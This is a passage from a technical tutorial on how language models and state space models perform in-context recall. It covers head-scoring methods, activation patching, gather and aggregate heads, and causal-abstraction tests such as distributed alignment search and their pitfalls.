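These figures describe typical lists. Koren and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the right answer on *every* list, even if all the interference adds up in the same direction. For 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, with *D* equal to *N*, this condition requires roughly 2,900 dimensions. The guarantee is of no practical use at this scale, because 1,024 dimensions are enough to give every token its own. The probabilistic formula requires far fewer dimensions because most of the interference cancels.

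Koren and colleagues varied *D* and *N* over a grid, trained each combination with several random seeds, and kept the best result to measure how much the model could store rather than how reliably training found the solution. For linear models, the accuracies fell near the curve predicted by the formula for both single-query and multi-query recall. The formula also described the full Mamba well after the researchers roughly halved *a* to fit the data, but its derivation does not carry over to that model.

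In this theory, adding layers has a similar effect to increasing *N*, because the number of layers multiplies *N* in the formula, so depth runs into the same ceiling set by *D*. Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that width helped more than depth when they trained Mamba to copy strings, although copying is a different task and training may be the cause. A model with 12 layers of width 1,024 scored 0%. Doubling the number of layers raised the score to 16%, while widening the 12-layer model to 1,408 raised it to 100%. Both larger models had 150 million parameters.

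The wide Mamba's errors in the seven-architecture comparison probably come from imperfect training rather than lack of space. For 32 pairs, 8,192 tokens and a width of 256, the formula predicts recall above 0.999 with *N* = 16, a common setting in Mamba.

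## Finding the attention heads that do recall in pretrained models

The two-layer attention models in the previous experiments have one head per layer, so patching at the layer boundary leaves little doubt about what each head does. Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, has 1,152 heads, and any of them could contribute to recall. Researchers usually start by scoring every head with a measure that takes little compute. They then ablate or patch the top scorers, do the same to randomly chosen heads for comparison, and trace connections between the heads that affect recall.

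### Scoring heads on repeated sequences

The most common score is based on attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, generate 50 random tokens, *r*₁ to *r*₅₀, and append a copy of the whole sequence, *r*′₁ to *r*′₅₀. A head's score adds up its attention weights from each token of the copy to the token that came next the first time:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}} .$$

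Yin and Steinhardt score each head by the share of its attention that goes from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They average this share, which is between 0 and 1, over 1,000 sequences. For example, in the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 A 2 C 3 F 9, a head scores well if it attends from the second C to the first 3.

One forward pass scores every head in the model, but a head can score well without doing the token matching that the score is meant to measure. The copy always starts 50 tokens after the original, so a head that always attended 49 tokens back would get a perfect score.

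### Why attention is not enough

An attention weight shows where a head gets its information from, but not what it copies from there. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, combine the two. If *u* is the vector that the output layer uses to score the correct answer, a head's direct contribution to that score from position *j* is

$$\phi_j = a_j \; u^{\top} W_O\, v_j .$$

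In their illustration, the model has to answer "Yuki" using a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but what it copies has almost no effect on the score for "Yuki". Head B gives the same phrase a weight of only 0.08 but raises the score by 1.3, so ranking the heads by attention would pick the wrong one.

Gema and colleagues tested their ranking on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares few words with it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest contributions reduced the score to 0.000. An older method selects heads whose most-attended token is the one the model outputs next, and ablating 50 of those reduced the score to 0.292. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

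The older method also combines measurements differently, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of looking at what a head copies. When Gema and colleagues kept their own procedure but used attention weights alone, ablating 50 heads left 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, one of the six models they tested, the attention-only ranking was better. Ablating its top 20 heads left 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method.

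There is also a risk of circularity, because removing heads that were selected for raising the correct answer's score will lower that score. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated heads that contributed just as strongly to the score, but mostly from text outside the relevant sentence, and performance hardly changed.

The contribution φ measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so a head that supplies information to later heads, such as the first head in an induction circuit, can score close to zero. This may partly explain why this method and activation patching shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

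*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks heads by intervening on their outputs, without using attention. It compares two prompts that share the same context. The first asks for a particular fact, and the second asks for something else. A head is necessary if zeroing its output makes the fact less likely as an answer. It is sufficient if copying its output from the first prompt into the second makes that answer more likely. Ablating the head must also hurt retrieval more than it hurts three control conditions, which excludes heads that the model needs in general.

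### Comparing top scorers with random heads

Removing any 100 heads can damage a model, so the effect of removing the highest-scoring heads means little without a control that removes random ones. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) made this control central to *Beyond Semantics*. Their prompts repeat one random token many times, with different random tokens after it each time, and end with the repeated token. They measured the average probability the model assigned to the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier.

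In four Transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating the top 1, 10, 50 and 100 induction heads lowered the probability more than ablating the same number of random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The absolute effects were tiny. The largest was a drop of 0.000224 in Llama-3.1-8B after removing the top 100 heads, while removing random heads left the probability almost unchanged. That drop was roughly a quarter of the starting probability, which was below about 0.001. The prompt partly explains the low values, since a token with 20 different successors has no single correct continuation. Still, the experiment measured a weak tendency to copy, and a task with one right answer would be a stronger test.

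State space models have no attention heads, so Bajaj and colleagues ablated individual channels, which are the numbers in a layer's output. They ranked channels by a gradient estimate of their effect on the correct token. The table gives the percentage of the copying signal lost when they removed top-ranked channels, then when they removed random ones. Negative values mean the signal grew.

| Model | 1% of channels | 5% of channels | 10% of channels |
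|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 67.8 / −91.7 | 98.4 / 6.2 | 94.2 / 58.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba, 7 billion | 11.2 / 35.7 | 92.6 / 11.0 | 90.4 / 38.5 |
| RecurrentGemma, 9 billion | −17.2 / 9.6 | 68.2 / 43.2 | 96.9 / 58.9 |

The contrast between removing selected and random channels is clearest at 5% for the two Mamba models. At 1%, random channels did more damage than selected ones in two of the three models. At 10%, even random removal destroyed between a third and three fifths of the signal. The comparison also favours the selected channels by design, because they were ranked by their estimated effect on the quantity being measured. The induction score doesn't have this problem, because it uses only attention. Bajaj and colleagues do not claim that these channels are equivalent to induction heads.

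### Gather heads and aggregate heads

A pair of heads can be easier to interpret than a long ranking. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found such a pair using MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which the model must output the letter of the correct option. The model has to know the fact and recall which letter goes with it.

They removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B until its MMLU score collapsed, then kept the smallest version that still worked. Its scores on other knowledge tests had fallen steadily, but it still got 66% on MMLU. This depended on two heads:

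1. A *gather head* in layer 16 collects the content of each answer option in the line break at the end of that option.
2. An *aggregate head* in layer 17 attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and copies mostly from the correct one.

This resembles induction, with a whole segment of text in place of a single key token. When Bick and colleagues removed all the heads in these two layers except the gather and aggregate heads, the model scored 66.3%. Also removing the gather head reduced the score to 24.4%, and removing the aggregate head instead reduced it to 25.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average score on the knowledge tests stayed at 39% throughout.

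The pruning exaggerates how much depends on these two heads, because it also removed other heads that could have done the same job. Bick and colleagues tested the intact model on a plain recall task, in which a dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84" is followed by a question about one key. With 20 pairs, accuracy was 85.6%, falling to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. These are large effects for single heads, but the model kept most of its recall accuracy.

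#### The same heads in recurrent models

A recurrent layer can also have something like an attention pattern. Writing out the state update from the first section, with matrices that may change at each token, gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(C_i\, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j\big)\, u_j .$$

The factor in front of *u_j* determines how much token *j* contributes at position *i*, as an attention weight does. Mamba-2 uses the same pattern for a group of channels, so the group is comparable to an attention head.

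Bick and colleagues looked for gather and aggregate heads in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. They pruned both models, then blocked every connection in the suspected heads except those needed for gathering and aggregating, and the MMLU scores held up. But the recurrent heads were weaker and spread their weight over neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

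Falcon-Mamba is better evidence than Llamba that recurrent models develop this mechanism on their own. Llamba's gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's, and it could have acquired this arrangement by imitating Llama.

Bick and colleagues say their finding disagrees with the first version of Arora, Rathi and colleagues' paper, which found that the two kinds of architecture used different mechanisms. They attribute the difference to small models and synthetic tasks. The later patches inside Mamba's layer 0 narrowed the gap. Segment length may explain why recall takes one layer in Arora, Rathi and colleagues' study and two in Bick and colleagues'. A convolution of width 4 can join a key to the value next to it, but an answer option can be much longer than four tokens.

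#### Effects on benchmarks

Bick and colleagues tested how much other tasks depend on these heads. They ranked heads by how much removing each one hurt the dictionary task, then disabled the top ones together in unpruned models. In Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, they disabled only attention heads. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | Knowledge tests |
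|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 68.1 → 38.1 | 27.3 → 9.4 | 68.5 → 64.8 |
| Zamba2-7B | 60 | 65.1 → 36.2 | 60.5 → 7.2 | 70.6 → 66.5 |
| Llamba-8B | 30 | 60.7 → 58.1 | Not tested | 69.1 → 68.2 |
| Llamba-3B | 30 | 52.5 → 41.2 | Not tested | 63.8 → 62.6 |

Bick and colleagues attribute Llamba-8B's small losses to redundancy. Many heads each contribute a little, so disabling some of them has little effect. The smaller Llamba doesn't fit this explanation well. Disabling its first ten heads lowered MMLU from 52.5% to 42.6%, and disabling 20 more made little difference.

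The format of a question also affects how much these heads matter. Disabling 20 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84.3% to 49.3% on a conversational version of the ARC-Challenge science questions. On the regular version, which compares the likelihoods of complete answers, the score fell only from 54.9% to 47.3%.

In a last experiment, Bick and colleagues replaced parts of a model instead of removing them. They built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to match the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most made no difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head identified earlier gave 44%, and adding a second head from the same layer gave the full 50%, which closed half of the gap to Llama.

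### Sparse and diffuse circuits

In these ablations, a few heads had large effects on their own. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found a recall task where this was not so. They studied quantisation, which represents a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. They rounded the inputs to every linear layer to four bits, which allows 15 levels, and asked which heads accounted for the resulting damage.

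They used activation patching with an unusual corruption. Both runs used the same prompt, but the original run came from the full-precision model and the corrupted run came from the compressed model. They restored a head's full-precision output and computed the restored fraction using the log probability of the answer. They ranked heads by attribution patching on 500 prompts and ran exact patches on 500 others, so that a head ranked highly by chance would not seem confirmed by the same data.

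The table shows Qwen3-4B on two tasks made from random tokens. In the recall task, the model retrieves a value from 16 key–value pairs. In the induction task, it repeats the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

| | Recall from 16 pairs | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full precision → compressed | 0.524 → 0.416 | 0.978 → 0.972 |
| Top 12 heads that help when restored alone | 0 | 7 |
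| Connections between top heads that help when restored alone | 0 of 122 | 6 of 120 |
| Restored fraction, top 10 heads | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Restored fraction, top 30 heads | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Restored fraction, top 100 heads | 0.86 | 0.68 |

No single head helped on the recall task, but restoring 30 of the 1,152 heads together recovered 0.71 of the gap (95% interval 0.57 to 0.84). Two other models gave similar results. Restoring 30 heads recovered 0.74 of the gap in Llama-3.2-3B, where only one of the top 12 heads helped alone, and 0.59 in Qwen3-1.7B, where only two did. For induction, ten of the top 12 heads helped alone in Llama-3.2-3B and eleven in Qwen3-1.7B.

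Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe the induction circuit as sparse and the damage to recall as collective. "Sparse" here means that individual heads have measurable effects, since the top 30 heads recovered less of the gap for induction than for recall. The connections between induction heads are uncertain, because about three of the 120 would appear to help by chance, and in Llama-3.2-3B only one of 118 did.

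Individual heads may still contribute to recall even though restoring single heads gave zero recovery. If 30 heads shared a recovery of 0.71 equally, each would account for only about 0.024, which could easily go undetected with 500 noisy prompts. In path patching, six of the top 12 heads did help when their restored output went directly to the final layer. The benefit disappeared when later components also received that output, perhaps because those components were still compressed and responded badly to a single corrected input.

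This experiment finds the heads where rounding damages recall, which may not be the heads that perform it. It could miss an essential head if rounding hardly affected that head. The results also depend on the type of corruption. When random noise of the same size replaced the rounding error in Qwen3-4B, accuracy still fell, but restoring the top 30 heads recovered none of the loss (the estimated fraction was −0.08, with a wide interval). In the two other models, restoring the top 30 heads recovered 0.96 and 0.55 of the loss.

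Sathyanarayanan and Xu found separate evidence linking a group of heads to recall itself. When they doubled the output of the 30 heads that attended most to the answer, recall accuracy rose from 0.420 to 0.541 in the compressed Qwen3-4B and from 0.519 to 0.609 in the full-precision model. Attention therefore identified a useful group of heads, but it predicted individual failures badly. A model based on how clearly each head's attention favoured the right key over its strongest competitor explained almost none of the errors.

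### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In a recall task, the answer is in the prompt. A prompt with a few worked examples, such as "France Paris, Italy Rome, Spain", also consists of pairs, but the answer, "Madrid", is not in it, so the model has to infer that the task is to name the capital. *Function-vector heads* carry this information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt identify these heads with a form of activation patching. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

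$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head restored}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

In seven of 12 Transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score had no overlap with the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores are correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

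This correlation confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing the top induction heads made models worse at learning from examples, which seemed to show that induction was responsible. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt this learning about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt it substantially.

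The result reverses with Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in three newer models. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Transformer, another started with four layers and grew during training by duplicating them, and the third ran one block of layers twice in each forward pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt performance more on 19 tasks with worked examples, while removing induction heads caused a larger drop in the improvement from early to late tokens.

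The balance between the two kinds of head still depended on how the model was built. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, so duplicating layers had copied a mechanism that the small model had already learned.

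The two kinds of head are also related through training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

Some heads may combine the two roles. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern such as "same, different, same" instead of repeating particular tokens. Their outputs can be seen as function vectors.

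## Testing a whole algorithm with causal abstraction

Patching and ablation identify the sites a model needs for recall. A proposed algorithm is a stronger claim, because it also specifies what information each site contains and how later steps use it. Researchers test such a claim by copying in an activation from a run on a different list and comparing the new output with the one predicted by each hypothesis about the activation's content.

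Causal abstraction is the theory behind this kind of test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set it out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and show that activation patching, path patching and ablation are special cases of it.

### When a network counts as following an algorithm

The algorithm takes the form of a *high-level causal model*, which consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. For recall, the inputs are the list and the query, and the output is a value. Three simple hypotheses differ in the variable that comes between them:

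| Hypothesis | Intermediate variable | Rule for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The queried key | Find this key in the list and return its value |
| Position | The matching pair's place in the list | Return the value at this place |
| Answer | The value that belongs to the queried key | Return this value |

All three give the right answer on every list, so accuracy cannot separate them.

An *alignment* assigns each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's activations, such as the query token's vector at the input to layer 1. It also includes a map τ from those activations to the variable's values. The parts assigned to different variables must not overlap, and some of the network can remain unassigned.

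The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input *x* and every intervention that the alignment covers,

$$\tau\big(N_{h \leftarrow a}(x)\big) = H_{X \leftarrow \tau(a)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

On the left, the experimenter overwrites site *h* in the network *N* with the activation *a*, lets the network finish, and then translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates first, sets the variable *X* in the algorithm *H* to the value that *a* stands for, and lets the algorithm finish. The two results must match. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats this consistency as the basic rule for many kinds of abstraction, including one for quantum circuits.

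Experimenters don't know in advance which vector represents "the queried key is A", so they use only activations that real inputs produce. If the queried key is A on some input, they treat the vector that the network produces on that input as representing A. If two inputs produce the same vector but differ in the variable's value, the hypothesis is false for that alignment.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

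The causal abstraction literature calls an activation patch an *interchange intervention*. The patched run uses the *base* input, and the new activation comes from a run on the *source* input. In the restoration experiments described earlier, the corrupted list was the base and the original list was the source.

Real networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. For a set *P* of base–source pairs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

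$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \,\Big],$$

where *N* and *H* now stand for the final outputs only, *h*(*s*) is the activation on the source input and *X*(*s*) is the variable's value there. The bracket counts 1 when the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are the same input, the patch changes nothing, and for an algorithm that solves the task the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

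On very small tasks, an experimenter can test every case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues hand-built a network that compares four shapes, each of three possible kinds. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 base–source pairs for changing one variable, and 531,441 combinations for changing two variables from two different sources. The network agreed with the algorithm on all of them. Recall has far too many possible lists to test them all, so the experimenter has to draw a sample.

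### Choosing lists that separate the hypotheses

In this example, the base input is the list A 2 C 3 F 9 with the query F, so the correct answer is 9. The source input is F 4 A 7 C 5 with the query A, so its answer is 7. The experimenter copies the query token's vector from the source run into the base run. If that vector contains the matching pair's position, the model should return the second value in the base list, which is 3. If it contains the queried key, the model should look up A in the base list and return 2. If it contains the source answer, the model should return 7, and if it contains nothing relevant, the output should stay at 9.

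Here are the predictions for this pair and four others, along with the outputs of an invented network:

| | Base | Source | Position | Key | Answer | Nothing relevant | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 2 C 3 F 9, query F | F 4 A 7 C 5, query A | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | A 2 C 3 F 9, query A | C 8 F 1 A 6, query F | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | C 5 A 1 F 7, query C | A 3 F 8 C 2, query A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
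| 4 | A 2 C 3 F 9, query F | A 6 C 4 F 1, query C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | F 6 A 4 C 8, query C | C 1 F 5 A 2, query F | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| IIA | | | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% | 0/5 = 0% | 1/5 = 20% | |

The key hypothesis is clearly the best of the four, though five pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate. The position hypothesis scores 20% only because of pair 4, where the keys come in the same order in both lists, so looking up C gives the same value as taking the second one. On the other four pairs, the key hypothesis is right three times and the position hypothesis is never right.

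If the experimenter always listed the keys in the same order, the two hypotheses would score the same no matter how many pairs the test included. Shuffling the keys mostly solves this. When both lists contain the same *N* keys in random order, the source's queried key is at the same place in both with probability 1/*N*, which is a third for three pairs and about 3% for 32. With thousands of possible keys, the experimenter must also ensure that the source's queried key occurs in the base list, because otherwise the key hypothesis has no value to return.

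The same swap would distinguish between the mechanisms in the seven-architecture comparison. In a model with two-layer induction, the query token still contains only the queried key at the input to layer 1, so the model should output 2 for the first pair. In a wide Mamba, that token already contains the answer, so the model should output 7. A model that uses pointer arithmetic should output 3.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) apply a similar design to multiple-choice questions in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Their original question asks about the colour of coconuts and has four options labelled X, C, P and A, the second of which is correct. In the source question, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option is correct. Copying a site's activation from the source question into the original should make the model answer A if the site holds the correct option's position, or D if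 it holds the label itself.

Muratore and Mathis also point out that IIA uses nothing from the algorithm except its output after the intervention. Two algorithms that make the same prediction for every pair in the test therefore get the same score, even if their internal steps have nothing in common.

### Learning which part of a vector to swap

A vector often contains several variables, and swapping all of it changes them all. Consider these two inputs, each with the query C at the end:

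Base: A 2 H 3 F 9 D 1 C

Source: A 2 C 7 F 9 D 1 C

After layer 0 of a model that uses two-layer induction, the source's vector at position 4 contains the 7 and a copy of C. If the experimenter moves the whole vector into the base run, the query matches the C and the model should output 7. If the experimenter moves only the copy of C, the model should output 3, because the base's value is still in place. That output would be evidence that the model stores the key and the value separately, as the induction algorithm requires.

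The experimenter now has to find the part of the vector that holds the copy of C, which need not be any particular set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, adds these values and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.8. The values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1).

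If the first neuron held the first input, copying that neuron from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would produce "true". But the neurons then sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output remains "false". The network does keep the inputs separate, but along axes rotated relative to the neurons. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then rotates back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the output is "true".

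*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, is the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced for finding such axes. In a common form, it learns a matrix *R* with *k* rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and patches only the part of the vector that lies along those rows:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

*R h* gives the vector's *k* coordinates along the learned axes. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and leaves the part of the base vector perpendicular to those axes unchanged. When *k* equals the vector's full width, the formula swaps the whole vector, as in ordinary patching.

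The training procedure for *R* is as follows:

1. Draw random base–source pairs and run the algorithm with the variable swapped, to find the output it predicts for each pair.
2. Run the network on the base with the patch above, starting from a random *R*.
3. Measure the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the patched network gives the predicted output a high probability.
4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce this loss, keeping its rows orthonormal and the network's own weights frozen.
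5. After training, compute IIA on pairs that played no part in it.

The experimenter still chooses the site and the size *k*, usually by trying several. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns the size. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value to use.

Held-out pairs matter because *R* has many free parameters. With a model width of 256 and *k* = 16, it has 4,096 entries, which could fit peculiarities of a small training set. Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported their main scores on the training pairs. Later work usually uses separate test pairs, but experimenters can still inflate the score by trying many subspace sizes and keeping the one that tests best. For recall, a stricter test would also include keys absent from the training pairs, since a subspace for "the queried key" should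 work for those too.

### What learned subspaces have revealed

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They compared three algorithms that solve the task. These are the best IIA scores for layers of 16 neurons with eight learned dimensions per variable, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

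| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair is equal, and whether the right pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only whether the left pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

For the first algorithm, the best result from searching over groups of individual neurons in layer 1 was 0.60, so DAS found structure that the older search had missed.

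A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so an alignment with a score of 1.00 should exist for the second algorithm too. The search probably failed to find it and reached only 0.90. A low score can result from a bad search as well as a false hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence than a high one.

A high score can also mislead when a subspace holds the inputs to a relation rather than the relation itself. In a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as the fact that "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split the subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. Swapping the whole subspace swapped both words, which had the same effect as swapping the relation. The left-equality subspace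 in the smaller network didn't split in this way.

A recall experiment can have the same problem. If the query token's vector carried the entire list together with the query, swapping it would produce the source's answer, 7, even though the model hadn't retrieved anything yet. The answer hypothesis would score perfectly at a site that didn't contain the answer. Trying to split the subspace, or checking whether a much smaller one also works, would help reveal this.

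Comparing scores across layers can also show where a model computes something. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained one subspace for the starting month and another for the answer. Copying the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. This worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18, but the score fell by about 80 percentage points just after it. The score for the answer month reached 100% after that layer. The model evidently combines the starting month and the number in layer 18.

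Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the model counts around the calendar from August to February or first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts the sum into a month. They copied the answer subspaces from month questions into plain addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model output the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, and it never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also led to different numbers.

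### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

DAS searches for any subspace that produces the predicted outputs, so it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). To see how this can happen, suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is −1 when the queried key is A and 1 when it is C, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but a later layer would output the value for C if it became 1.

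Now patch along the diagonal direction between the two, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, with the base (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0). The coordinates along *v* are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so

$$h_{\text{new}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The output changes to the value for C, as the key hypothesis predicts, but the network never uses this route without the patch. The first number correlates with the key, the second affects the output, and the patch connects them. Swapping either number alone, or both together, would have had no effect.

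Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion. They describe it mainly for single directions but show that it also occurs in larger subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides the rotated vector into a block for each variable and a leftover block for activity with no effect on behaviour. In this scheme, the first number belongs in the leftover block, but the learned direction wrongly includes it.

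In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. Intuitive and desirable explanations can also satisfy it, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The group includes all five researchers who wrote the original DAS paper, but it acknowledges that the examples have helped the field.

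The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the two-number example shows that they are still possible. In that example, patching the whole vector has no effect while patching along *v* has a large one, which would be strange if *v* held the variable. Another warning sign is that the patched vector (0, 1) differs from every vector the network produces on real inputs.

### Nonlinear alignments can fit almost any algorithm

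DAS rotates the vector and swaps coordinates, which assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In principle, an experimenter could apply any reversible function φ to both vectors, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then apply the inverse.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on φ, any network that solves a task passes the test for every algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes conditions that real language models roughly meet, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has, for every possible output, some activation that would produce it.

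In recall, if every list produces a distinct activation, a powerful enough φ can identify the base and the source from their activations, as with a lookup table. It can then arrange the coordinates so that each swap makes the network output whatever the chosen algorithm predicts. An experimenter could train φ to produce 3 for the first pair in the table above to confirm the position hypothesis, or 2 to confirm the key hypothesis, but in either case the alignment would be doing the recall.

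Sutter and colleagues found that training a reversible neural network as φ can come close to this result. They used indirect object identification, the task with two names described earlier. Language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, reached an IIA of 100%. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ was almost perfect from the start of the model's training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its IIA broadly followed the model's accuracy.

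These scores came from held-out pairs, so testing on new pairs does not prevent this problem, because a nonlinear φ can learn a general procedure for producing the predicted outputs. It can also erase differences between layers. On the equality task from the table above, the linear scores fell sharply in layer 3, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found, but a nonlinear φ scored nearly perfectly in every layer for both equality algorithms. It failed on the algorithm that stores the first object, scoring around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their φ was too small for that algorithm, so the theorem does not mean that every alignment is easy to learn.

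Muratore and Mathis restrict φ to linear maps so that the theorem does not apply. This requires assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. If a linear search fails, the network might therefore still encode the variable in a curve or some other nonlinear form.

Linear maps can also score above chance on random networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks with a 16-number input. The score stayed at chance with small hidden layers but rose when the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input, because a larger random space gives the search more directions to choose from. A recall study can check for this by training an equally large *R* on an untrained copy of the model. If the hypothesis scores 90% on the trained model and 85% on the untrained one, most of the 90% comes from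 the search for *R*.

More than one hypothesis may pass these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes DAS as a "what-then-where" method, which starts from a proposed algorithm and then looks for it in the network. DAS therefore cannot find an algorithm that nobody proposed. Sutter and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that several algorithms can align with the same network.

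### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

In the worked example, the key hypothesis scored 80% because the network's output did not change on the fifth pair. In a larger sample, such failures might be random noise, or they might all occur on one kind of list. An average can't distinguish the two. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out, with four steps:

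1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that mistakes on the task don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find an alignment with DAS or by patching whole vectors.
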